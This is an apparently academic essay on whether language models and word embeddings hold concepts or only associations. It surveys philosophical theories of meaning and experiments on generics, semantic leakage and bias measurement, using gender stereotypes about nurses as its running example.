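Most of the dispute is about how much information expressions carry, and here Bender and Koller rely on a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It can handle small talk, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can send the sort of praise that followed similar messages in the past. But when she is running from a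 bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Any meaning in its earlier replies came from her, since she assumed the sender meant something by them.

On this view, a model that has learned only from text has no concept of a nurse for a stereotype to distort. To form that concept, it would have to connect the word "nurse" with nurses, or with what speakers want to say about them.

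The octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what language models can do. GPT-2, a 2019 model, answered Bender and Koller's bear question with an irrelevant threat, whereas current chatbots give sensible advice. This does not refute the argument, because the chatbots have learned from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from exercises in which people have labelled how one passage relates to another. Developers now train the leading models on images and on people's judgements of their answers, so the premise that a model is trained only on expressions no longer holds for them, though it still holds for word2vec.

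### Meaning as a role among other representations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, disagree with Bender and Koller about where meaning lies. They think the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. They argue that nobody learns what the term means by surveying all the possible stamps. If a country made its stamps out of glass, or sold and tracked them entirely online, people would still recognise them as stamps because they would still pay for them and use them to get letters delivered. Similarly, when credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one.

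If the theory is right, a model can acquire meaning by learning how concepts relate to each other. People's concepts shaped the sentences they wrote, so text carries some information about these relations, and a model that predicts text well has probably learned many of them. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model can reconstruct the main layout of colour space from text alone. They also point to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. It often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it was never shown one. They do not claim that the models' meanings match people's in every respect, and they treat reference to real things as one optional part of a concept's role.

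Bender and Koller could accept some of this. Piantadosi and Hill mention words like "justice" that refer to no particular object, but Bender and Koller already allow for intents about abstract and imaginary things. Their main disagreement is about how much of people's thinking a learner could reconstruct from their writing, which is an empirical question that a description of the training process cannot settle.

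For Piantadosi and Hill, a model would have a stereotyped concept of a nurse if "nurse" played the same role in its processing as in a prejudiced person's thinking. If told only that Alex is a nurse, the model would conclude that Alex is a woman and draw further conclusions from that. Cosine similarity is too crude to show this because it is the same in both directions, whereas concluding that a nurse is probably a woman is very different from concluding that a woman is probably a nurse.

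Role theories also face an old objection, which Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) examine for word vectors in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to every other word, a change anywhere in the vocabulary changes every word's meaning. No two people know exactly the same words and understand them all in the same way, so no two people would mean the same thing by "nurse". But communication seems to require that speaker and listener give a word the same meaning. Since people do communicate, the objection goes, meaning cannot depend on all those relations.

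Grindrod and colleagues answer by distinguishing absolute instability, a change in the vectors' positions, from differential instability, a change in their distances from one another. Suppose the vector for "nurse" is (1, 0) and the vector for "woman" is (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. Rotating both by 90 degrees changes every coordinate, giving (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), but the cosine is still 0.8.

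Only differential instability, in which a word's relations to other words change, could threaten communication. Grindrod and colleagues built two small models from growing amounts of text and found that this kind of change has limits. The more often and consistently people use a word, the less its relations to other words change.

This saves role theories only if people can communicate with similar rather than identical meanings. That seems plausible, but someone still has to specify how similar the meanings must be. The finding also does not show that vectors have meanings, a question that Grindrod and colleagues deliberately set aside. For an auditor, the distinction explains why two training runs that share no coordinates can still produce similar WEAT scores. The finding suggests that scores are least reliable for rare words, such as uncommon first names.

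### What people do with word meanings

A word's representation could have the right relations to others and still be useless for most of what people do with words. Lake and Murphy list five such uses and illustrate them with a family dinner. People describe what they see, such as a dirty knife. They choose words to ask for what they want, such as a particular kind of knife. They act on other people's requests. They understand combinations such as "butter knife", which a listener may need to do to fetch the right one, and new combinations such as "apartment dog". They also change their beliefs because of what they hear, so children who hear that forks go on the left may later lay the table that way.

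Lake and Murphy argue that an account of what words mean to people must support all these uses. The vectors and language models available in 2021 did not, so in their view those systems did not represent meaning as people do. The systems lacked a basis in perception and action, had too little connection to desires, goals and beliefs, and could not combine words flexibly enough.

They credited the newer systems with capturing similarity. In an older method called latent semantic analysis, the nearest neighbours of "dog" included "leash" and "kennel", which go with dogs but are not like them. Word2vec-style vectors computed from 630 billion words gave "puppy", "canine" and "cat" instead.

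Knowing how similar a word is to other words is not enough to know how to use it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues reduced words to scores on three scales, roughly good to bad, strong to weak and tense to relaxed. Lake and Murphy observe that someone could know all three scores to three decimal places without knowing whether the word was a noun or a verb. A gender score has the same limitation. It places "nurse" somewhere between "he" and "she" but contains nothing about medicine, so it cannot be the concept of a nurse, though it may reflect part of it.

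The list of five abilities is still useful, but the verdict that models lack them is partly out of date. Current models describe photographs, carry out instructions and interpret phrases that nobody has used before. They also use new information during a conversation, although this usually doesn't change their stored parameters. Researchers still dispute whether models ever choose words because of their own desires. Piantadosi and Hill would add that a concept can be meaningful before it is complete, since people had a concept of water long before anyone knew it was H₂O. But a table of word vectors alone still has none of the five abilities.

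The list also suggests some direct tests for a stereotyped concept. One is to give a model that can process images pictures of a woman and a man in the same scrubs. If it labels the woman a nurse and the man a doctor, that would show the stereotype affecting how the model applies these words to people, which measuring distances between words cannot do.

### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even a language model's fluent and useful answers are, strictly speaking, meaningless. Their first premise is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge her statement false, although there is a sports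 bat in the window, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages and something about the speaker must determine which one is in use. The intentions can be implicit, so a speaker need not be able to put them into words.

The second premise is that language models have no such intentions. They process text as tokens, which are often fragments with no meaning of their own, and they learn only to predict further tokens. The same kind of system can process protein sequences. If both premises are true, the outputs mean nothing, and readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning", as they would if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand.

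They use a similar argument against conceptual role theory. The role of "and" is to let people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". An electrical AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning anything. A pattern of relations therefore does not determine what it is about, or whether it is about anything. This is a serious problem for the view that structure is enough for meaning, though a pattern among tens of thousands of words allows far fewer rival interpretations than a circuit with two inputs.

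The case against intentions is less convincing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that the letters of "bat" receive the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the vector that enters the model, because attention then adjusts it to the context.

Lake and Murphy had measured the effect in BERT by comparing "bank" in different sentences with other words in a neutral sentence. In "She swims toward the bank", the vector for "bank" had a cosine of 0.74 with "shore" and 0.51 with "ATM". In "She deposits it at the bank", the cosine was 0.51 with "shore" and 0.66 with "ATM". Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so a vector that separates the two senses and affects the next word is at least a candidate for part of one. They would answer that vectors are as open to interpretation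 as letters.

Another reply is that a model can borrow meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, as in Kripke's Gödel case, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that she must at least intend to use the name as they did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. The disagreement is then about whether a language model can have even this modest intention.

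If the argument succeeds, a model that writes about a nurse and "her" patients has said nothing about nurses and has no stereotyped concept of them. The model could still do harm. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from ersatz meanings, and people could pick up stereotypes the same way. A screening program can also rank applicants even if the strings it processes mean nothing.

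### Matching structures

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that language models have both inferential and referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and what they are about.

Søgaard argues for inferential semantics by noting that language models are generally too small to memorise all their training text, yet do well on text they have never seen. He infers that they must be making informed guesses, and that good guesses require a broad network of relations between concepts, which he calls a world model.

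He argues that models also have referential semantics, citing translation as evidence. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from separate vectors for two languages without any translations to start from, which he says would be impossible if models had learned only grammar and inferences. The method works because the distances between words in one language are much like those between their counterparts in the other, so a program can find a transformation that aligns the two sets of vectors. Similar mappings connect language models' vectors to those of image models and to recordings of brain activity.

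Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics because it ties words to other representations of the world rather than to the world itself. He thinks external causes also matter, especially for names, which refer through a history of use. But a history of use cannot be sufficient. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Both have the same causal connection to the text, but only the model that relies on "slams" seems to have understood it.

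The argument from dictionaries is open to question because speakers of different languages lead broadly similar lives and write about them, so their texts could have similar structures even if the models understood nothing. Bender and Koller accept that accurate translation might not require understanding. Researchers also construct the mapping themselves, and its existence does not prove that the model uses the structure. Søgaard replies that models whose structure matches better also perform better, and that models use the geometry of their vectors to draw analogies. This is good evidence that the structure matters to performance, but a well-organised summary of text might improve performance just as much without referring to anything outside the text.

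By Søgaard's criteria, a model has a stereotyped concept of nurses only if being a woman is among the relations it uses in its inferences about them. Matching structures cannot show this, because most nurses are women in many countries, and the vectors would line up across languages whether the model had a stereotype or had only recorded a statistic. The example of Benny suggests a better test. Two models might both complete "Maria is a nurse, so she works at the" with "hospital", one because of "nurse" and the other because of "Maria" and "she". Changing the sentence to "Mario is a nurse, so he works at the" would tell the two models apart.

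### Vectors as descriptions of text

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* takes a position between these camps. On this view, word vectors represent something, but the vector for "nurse" does not represent nurses. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in terms of the state's function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a thing's function in this sense is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for.

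Mallory uses a version based on the consumer, the mechanism that uses the representation. Roughly, a state represents whatever must be true for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. A honeybee's dance represents the location of nectar because the bees that follow it find food only if the dance matches the location. The dance also directs the bees there. Ruth Millikan, who developed this approach, called states that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu representations".

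Mallory argues that word embeddings are representations of this kind. Word2vec's training keeps the changes to a vector that improve predictions about neighbouring words. The mechanism that uses the vector for "nurse" therefore works properly only if the vector matches the contexts in which "nurse" appears. Mallory concludes that the vector describes facts about those contexts.

An audit of embeddings could then establish what the texts are like and whether the vectors describe them accurately. If "nurse" appears in much the same contexts as "she", a vector that reflects this is correct. It is not prejudiced about nurses, because it describes only how the word is used. But when rare names end up near unpleasant words merely because they are rare, the vectors misdescribe the texts. Responsibility for a stereotype would lie with the writers, with whoever chose the texts, or with a company that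 used a description of texts as if it described job applicants.

However, a representation can acquire new consumers, meaning systems that use it. Suppose a hospital builds word vectors into a hiring program and keeps the program because it selects good nurses. The vectors then have a new function, so under the theory they may come to represent something about nurses. In a 2023 talk, Mallory concentrated on word2vec, without attention mechanisms or later fine-tuning, and aimed only to indicate how the approach extends to other networks. Søgaard points out that developers train current models to predict words but also select them for their abilities. If developers keep a model because it answers questions about healthcare correctly, its internal states may have the function of tracking facts about healthcare, and a stereotype could then misrepresent nurses.

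### "Nurse" in fixed vectors and in current models

Word2vec uses the same vector for "nurse" in every sentence, so it cannot infer from a particular sentence that a nurse is a woman, or withdraw that inference. Even on Piantadosi and Hill's account, the vector could at most supply material for a concept, and another program would have to draw the inferences. An auditor who has measured only a table of fixed vectors therefore has little basis for saying that the table contains a stereotyped concept.

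Current language models still contain such a table where text enters the model. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, reports that in one version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" in this table include "horses", "dog" and "cattle", much as they might in word2vec. Other researchers have used word2vec vectors as the input table of such a model without losing accuracy on a document classification task. An auditor who examines only the input table learns no more about concepts than one who examines word2vec.

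After that point, attention also uses text outside the sentence, so the vectors for "Birds fly" are different if a sentence about London comes first. Anyone comparing "nurse" in two sentences therefore has to keep the text around those sentences the same.

These models also answer questions, so an auditor can test what they infer. When a text doesn't specify a nurse's sex, a model with a stereotyped concept would assume that the nurse is a woman and use that assumption later, such as when estimating the nurse's height. If the nurse then turned out to be a man, the model would revise those conclusions together. A mere association would be more likely to have scattered effects, such as a stray "she" after the nurse had been identified as a man. Researchers have also begun to test whether models distinguish properties that things have because of their kind from properties that are merely correlated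 with that kind.

A model that predicts "she" for a nurse may be using a correct statistic about the workforce. To rule this out, the auditor can state that a particular ward employs equal numbers of male and female nurses. A model relying on the statistic should then predict "he" about half the time. If the model understands the statement but still treats almost every nurse on the ward as a woman, and reasons from that assumption, the auditor has evidence of a stereotyped concept.

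## Experiments that tell a concept from an association

To tell a concept from an association, experimenters usually keep the words as constant as possible, change the meaning of the text, and check whether the model's answer changes too. For example, telling a model that half the nurses on a ward are men changes the meaning but keeps the word "nurse" and its usual associations. Similarly, "Sam is a nurse" and "Sam walked past a nurse" both put "Sam" near "nurse", but only the first gives Sam's job. A system that had only an association between the words would treat the two sentences much alike.

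Experimenters can also compare properties that are equally common in a kind but belong to it for different reasons. If a model treats them differently, its answers depend on more than how often the kind and property occur together.

### Wings and passengers

"Airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers" are generics, sentences that make a general claim about a kind without a word like "all" or "most". Both are true, but airplanes have wings because of the kind of thing they are, while carrying passengers is just something they often do. The psychologists Prasada and Dillingham called the link to wings a principled connection and the link to passengers a statistical connection.

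*The Language of Generalization* (2016) describes their test, which asks whether the kind can explain the property. It makes sense to say that dogs have four legs because they are dogs, but not that they wear collars because they are dogs. Principled connections also support claims about how things ought to be. Dogs are supposed to have four legs, so a three-legged dog is missing something, while an empty airplane is still a good airplane. The difference matters for stereotypes, because someone who ties nurses to women only statistically will find a male nurse unusual, but someone who sees the connection as principled may think he is not quite a proper nurse.

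The two sentences about airplanes have the same grammatical form, so some psychologists concluded that people could not learn the distinction from associations in language. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) tested whether language models could. The researchers wrote 208 generics and recruited 91 native English speakers in the United States, 84 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants rated how true each sentence was, both on its own and with a phrase like "because they are airplanes" in front. They also rated the property's prevalence (how likely airplanes are to have it) and its cue validity (how likely an unknown thing with the property is to be an airplane). Nobody rated the same generic twice.

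"Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9 on a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), and 2.6 with the "because" phrase. The sentence about passengers fell from 1.8 to 0.6 with the same phrase. Wings are more common on airplanes than passengers are, so prevalence could have explained the difference. But the "because" ratings predicted which sentences expressed a principled connection almost as well after Hu and colleagues controlled for prevalence.

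They then examined six older models: BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT and GPT-2. For each sentence they took the cosine between the vectors for the kind ("airplanes") and the property ("have wings"), after removing the seven directions in which the vectors varied most. Principled properties lay closer to their kinds than statistical ones did, but the difference largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for prevalence, and only ALBERT's result stayed marginally above zero. These vectors apparently reflected how common a property was and little else about its connection to the kind.

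GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better. Hu and colleagues gave them the same rating questions as the human participants, 15 times per sentence, and averaged the answers. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's "because" ratings barely predicted the type of connection (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), while GPT-4's predicted it strongly (t = 5.18, p < 0.00001).

The method changed along with the models, from cosines to prompts. A cosine between "airplanes" and "have wings" cannot include the word "because", so the older models were never tested on the question that best separated the two kinds of property in people. Their vectors might have contained the distinction in a form that cosine could not detect. Hu and colleagues also compared each system's scores with people's "because" ratings item by item. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.28 for the older models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4, so the largest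 increase coincided with the change of method.

GPT-3.5 answered the same prompts as GPT-4 but produced a weak result, so asking a model directly is not enough to produce GPT-4's strong one. Something about GPT-4 itself must have mattered. The comparison does not show why the six older models failed.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a system can in principle learn the distinction from language alone. GPT-4 is imperfect evidence for that claim because its developers had fine-tuned it to answer questions and had not disclosed its training data. The analysis also controlled for how common people think a property is, which differs from how often the words appear together in text. GPT-4 could have relied on subtler patterns of wording, such as writers describing wings as parts of airplanes. The paper went online in 2026, but it comes from a 2024 conference and its newest model has long been superseded.

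### Ducks, radios and engineers

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (October 2026), Abassy, Feng and colleagues returned to the question with twelve models and 84 generics, which Prasada and his colleagues had sorted into seven types of twelve sentences each. All twelve models rated properties with a principled connection to their kind as more characteristic of it than other properties. In nine of the models, the ranking of the seven types also followed people's ratings.

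Principled properties are usually more common, so a model could do well by tracking prevalence. The hardest comparison is therefore between sentences like "Ducks lay eggs" and sentences like "Cars have radios". Only female ducks lay eggs, and people rate properties like this as slightly less prevalent than properties like having a radio (69% against 74%). A model that relied on prevalence would get the order wrong. The table gives the difference between the two groups' ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3, after Abassy and colleagues controlled for each model's own estimates of prevalence.

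| Model | "Ducks lay eggs" group minus "Cars have radios" group | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.41 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.10 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.16 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.49 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.41 | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.24 | No (p = 0.055) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.17 | No |
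| OLMo-3-7B | −0.23 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.12 | No |

Seven of the twelve models pass, the two reasoning models by a wide margin. This supports the finding that some language models draw the distinction for reasons other than prevalence. It also weakens the idea that only very large models can draw it, since Mistral-7B passes with about 7 billion parameters while a Llama model ten times its size leans the other way. Because small models can pass when asked directly, the cosine method may partly explain why the older models failed, although even Mistral-7B is about sixty times larger than BERT.

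The test was easier than the earlier one in that the model was told that some properties are characteristic of a kind and others merely common, and then asked which sort this was. With the "because they are airplanes" question, the model had to work out that distinction itself. The sentences also come from a well-known 2013 paper that may have been in the models' training data, and groups of twelve are too small for confidence about any single model.

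Most of the study concerns when models accept a generic at all. It starts from a rule that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to people's ratings of sentences that attribute a property to a kind:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptability from −3 to +3, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. If only 10% of a kind have a property, but the property is a strong sign of the kind (C = 2.5), the rule gives an acceptability of 1.24, so people would tend to accept the sentence, as they accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria". If C is −1 instead, acceptability is −2.47, a clear rejection. At a prevalence of 90%, the same change in C lowers acceptability only from 2.44 to 1.53. Models combined prevalence and cue validity in a similar way, though less clearly.

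Sentences about people did not follow the rule. The models accepted that most engineers are male, yet they rejected "Engineers are male" more firmly than the rule predicts and called it inaccurate. People also resist such sentences, but less strongly. The models may be responding to the fact that a generic sentence claims more about engineers than a head count does, or developers may have trained them to reject anything that sounds like a stereotype. Their answers to this question fit both explanations, so an auditor who asked whether nurses are women and got a firm no would learn little about how the model treats nurses in other contexts.

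### All, most or some

If generics are not head counts, it is natural to ask what a model takes them to claim. Collacciani et al. (2024) found that language models were not very sensitive to the difference between words like "all" and "some". Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, found more sensitivity by measuring only the words that state the property. For "Tigers have stripes", they put "all", "most" or "some" in front and calculated how surprising the model found "stripes" each time:

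H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier words)

Here the tᵢ are the n tokens after the verb. The quantifier with the lowest H fits best. On 2,873 sentences from the web, the measure usually recovered the quantifier the writer had used. For generics, "some" fitted best in about a fifth of cases.

They also tried it on 504 stereotypes. "All" usually fitted negative stereotypes best, while "most" fitted positive ones. Rewording "Catalans" as "people who are Catalan" made "some" much more common for the negative sentences. Some of the groups were invented, as in "craguils are murderers", so the model could not have learned anything about them from its training text. "All" was still the best fit for negative claims about them, even after the rewording and even in a version of the model tuned to follow instructions.

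The invented names are a good control for learned associations with particular groups. But the result may only reflect how people write. If they often put "all" before a group they are insulting, "murderers" will be easier to predict after "all", whether or not the model would conclude that a particular craguil is dangerous.

*Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, compares thousands of sentences and reports that models' probabilities separate generics from sentences with explicit quantifiers. From this it argues that a generic does not contain a hidden "most". That would fit the models' treatment of engineers, but two expressions can appear in different contexts and still mean the same thing, so there is a similar gap here between wording and meaning.

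Asking what follows from a generic comes closer to testing its meaning. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies. The inference is no longer reasonable once we learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, even though "bird" and "fly" are still in the text. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of this kind. Several of the leading models of the time handled many of the patterns well, but most models either confused a reasonable inference with a logically certain one or treated generics as if they began with "all".

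Such a mistake would matter for stereotypes, because a model that took "nurses are women" to cover every nurse would treat a male nurse as a contradiction instead of an exception. But Kirkpatrick and Sterken took their inference patterns from logic, and their answer key reflects expert judgement. People resist some of these inferences too, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks an ability people have.

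### A word that applies to somebody else

Semantic leakage occurs when a word in the context shifts a model's answer even though the text does not apply the word to the subject, or gives no reason for it to matter. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). When they told GPT-4o that a man liked yellow and asked for his job, it answered that he was a school bus driver.

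Idioms give the clearest cases. After a prompt in which a woman gave a colleague "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 described the envelopes of the invitations he later sent out as bright green. The idiom means permission, so the colour can only have come from the literal sense of "green".

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues compared each model's answer to a prompt containing an extra word with its answer to a control prompt without that word. They counted how often the first answer was closer in meaning to the word, using three automatic measures of similarity. Without leakage the rate should be 50%. All 13 models were above that, with rates from 61% to 86% depending on the model and the measure. The rate shows how often an answer moved towards the word but not how far, because a tiny difference in similarity counts as much as a large one.

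A preference for yellow does tell us a little about the man, and a model might infer too much from it when building a consistent character. In October 2026, *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen) tested this explanation by telling nine models that Henry liked koalas and then asking for Michael's favourite food. The models were the basic and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model still leaked, and four leaked more when the preference was someone else's than when it was Michael's own.

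They then ran the same kind of test on gender, with 124 concepts that have a stereotyped gender, such as nursing, ballet and hardware stores. The model had to give a person's likely gender. In the direct condition, the person was involved with the concept, for example by shopping at a cosmetics store. In the indirect condition, the person only walked past the store, or saw a job advertisement for a nurse. The control for walking past the store was a person walking down the street.

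In the control, 14.2% of responses were female. The figure rose to 34.8% when a concept with a female stereotype appeared near the person in the text but wasn't connected with them. Across male and female concepts, this indirect condition produced 73% as much shift towards the stereotype as the direct condition, where the text did connect the two. So only about a quarter of the effect depended on that connection.

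Part of this has innocent explanations. Women may be somewhat more likely than men to walk past a nail salon. A reader who is given one detail and then asked about gender may also assume that the detail is there for a reason. Chen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people might well have made similar guesses.

In a second measurement, the researchers left out the question, gave the four basic models only the opening sentence, and compared the probabilities of female and male words coming next, such as "She" and "He". On average, the log-odds moved towards the stereotype by 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one. The indirect shift was therefore 81% as large as the direct one, with a range from 63% for Qwen 2.5 to 92% for Mistral. With natural logarithms, a shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 concepts moved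 the models in the stereotyped direction.

This makes it unlikely that the question caused the effect. But a basic model predicts how a text will continue. If stories that mention cosmetics stores more often have heroines, "She" is a good prediction and need not reflect any belief about the person on the pavement.

The controls were also imperfect. Somebody "walking down the street" differs from somebody outside a shop in more than the shop's stereotype, and gender-neutral concepts also shifted the models slightly towards female words. This shift cancels out when male and female concepts are averaged, but it may have inflated the figures for female concepts alone.

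The gender results come from mostly small, older models, but leakage persists in newer ones. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) found that a secret word in the prompt still influenced stories by models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and that leakage increased with model size in two model families. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that leakage decreased with size among basic Llama models, so we can't assume that larger models will leak either less or more.

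The indirect condition is more informative for an auditor. Employment statistics might justify guessing that a nurse is a woman, but they give very little reason to change a guess about the gender of someone who has only seen an advertisement for a nurse.

### The missing minimal pair

Many bias tests use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single element. The tester compares the probability a model assigns to a property after "boys" and after "girls", and takes the higher one as the model's stereotype. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Minimal Pair* that these tests vary the group but not what the sentence says about it.

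They use Llama-3.1-8B to illustrate the problem. The model assigned a higher probability to both "are good at math" and "are bad at math" after "Girls" than after "Boys". The average log-probability per token, where numbers closer to zero mean higher probability, was −2.82 after "Girls" and −3.15 after "Boys" for "are good at math", and −2.78 and −3.26 for "are bad at math". If the first difference were evidence that the model represents girls as better at maths, the second would, by the same reasoning, be evidence that it represents them as worse.

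The remedy is to subtract one comparison from the other:

B = [good(boys) − good(girls)] − [bad(boys) − bad(girls)]

This gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. The positive result associates boys with being good at maths, the opposite of what the first pair suggested. Across nine models and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes showed this kind of contradiction. WEAT has always included the second contrast by using two lists of attribute words, but Stepanova and colleagues observe that many newer tests dropped the second list.

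They also propose a measure of strength based on mutual information, which is how much knowing the group tells one about the property. It turns the two scores for each group into a share for the stereotyped property:

q = exp(good) / [exp(good) + exp(bad)]

In the example, q is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls. The mutual information compares these values with their average, and for two equally weighted groups it lies between 0 and 1 bit. Here it is about 0.001 bits, so the stereotype that emerges after the correction is extremely weak. The measure is never negative, so opposite biases do not cancel out when researchers average it over many stereotypes.

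To check their method, Stepanova and colleagues applied it to ordinary objects and pairs of opposite properties, such as hot and cold. The models' scores did very well at separating things people describe as hot from things they describe as cold. Results were less stable when the wording changed. When the researchers split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength in each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.62. An auditor who tests a single wording could therefore easily rank the stereotypes in the wrong order.

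The second pair removes a real error, but the test still doesn't measure concepts. A model could score "The oven is hot" above "The oven is cold" because "oven" often appeared near "hot" in its training text. The corrected score shows which of two opposite properties the model associates more strongly with a group, but not whether the model represents that connection as principled or statistical, or whether it would apply the property to a particular boy.

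### From answers to an inner concept

All the tests so far rely on what models write or the probability they assign to a phrase. Abassy and colleagues also intervened inside six of the smaller models. While a model processed a question about a property, they recorded its hidden state, the vector it was computing at that point. They then looked for the direction in which the state changed as the model rated properties more characteristic, with the other factors held constant.

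Pushing the state along this direction made all six models rate generics as more acceptable, by 0.18 to 1.52 points per unit of push. A push of the same size in a random direction changed the rating by at most 0.11 points. The researchers made the change before the model had processed the instructions about the answer format, so they were not just pushing it towards a higher number. When they limited the push to the size of differences that occur naturally between sentences, the effect shrank to at most 0.40 points and vanished in one model.

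This is better evidence of an inner distinction than a correct answer is, because changing the internal state changed the judgement. But the researchers found the direction using the models' own ratings, and it could correspond to some related property instead. They did not test generics about social groups separately, so we don't know whether these models represent being a woman as characteristic of nurses.

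A model that passed every test might still be relying on finer patterns in text than the experimenter had controlled for. Piantadosi and Hill would care little about this if the model still drew the right inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however, would want evidence of intentions, which none of these experiments provides.

Failure is ambiguous too. A person who knows what a nurse is may still picture a woman on hearing the word. Similarly, leakage shows that associations influence a model's answers where they should not, but the model could still have a sound concept of a nurse.

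An invented occupation would give the experimenter tighter control over the words. The experimenter could tell a model that "velters" set broken bones because that is their job, and that they happen to wear green, mentioning each property equally often. The experimenter would then ask what a velter is supposed to do and whether someone wearing blue could be one. Word counts would not help the model answer. Success would show that the model can form a concept from a description, but its existing concept of a nurse could still be stereotyped.

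## Whether a stereotype is part of a word's meaning

In the 2016 draft of the paper that introduced WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues argued that a concept and its stereotype may be inseparable. They wrote that "bias is identical to meaning" and that nobody can use language meaningfully without taking in human bias. Calling someone's concept of a nurse stereotyped suggests that the concept would be better without the stereotype. But if Caliskan and colleagues are right, an engineer who removes the tie between "nurse" and "woman" from a model also damages what the model has learned about the word "nurse".

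### "Bias is meaning"

"Bias" here means any regular skew in how people use a word, which makes the claim less strange than it sounds. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language*, a post by Arvind Narayanan on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, divides biases into prejudices that society rejects, facts about the world such as who does which job, and harmless associations. Narayanan, one of the draft's three authors, adds that algorithms have no good way of telling these apart.

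"Meaning" also had a special sense. In a blog post that August, Bryson (2016), another co-author, started from the idea that a word's meaning is exactly how people use it. On that definition, every association is part of a word's meaning, including gut reactions that no dictionary would list.

On this view, the tie between "nurse" and "she" is part of the word's meaning because people use the two words near each other, and a program that deletes it leaves a less accurate record of the word. Caliskan and colleagues compared two tasks. Gender associations would do harm in a program that judges job applicants, but a program that reads old job advertisements to work out whether men or women did the work would need them. They also doubted that anyone could give engineers a fixed list of prejudices to delete, because people's views of what counts as prejudice keep changing. For example, vectors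 reproduce the stigma attached to mental illness, and it is unclear who should decide whether to correct it.

They proposed leaving the representation alone and correcting what the system does with it. People can learn that gender no longer determines who stays at home, and act on that even if the old association still shows up in a timed sorting task. An AI system might need a similar component for explicit rules. Bryson later gave the example of phone keyboards, which predict words from ordinary usage but never suggest certain offensive ones.

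Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, accepted the results but not the conclusion. In a comment under the Princeton CITP post, he wrote that he could not see how being female was part of what "nurse" means. He also suspected that "bias is meaning" was circular. If meaning is defined as the pattern of use, the claim is true by definition, and no experiment could have shown it. Bryson replied that saying all bias is meaning might go too far, but she maintained that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use.

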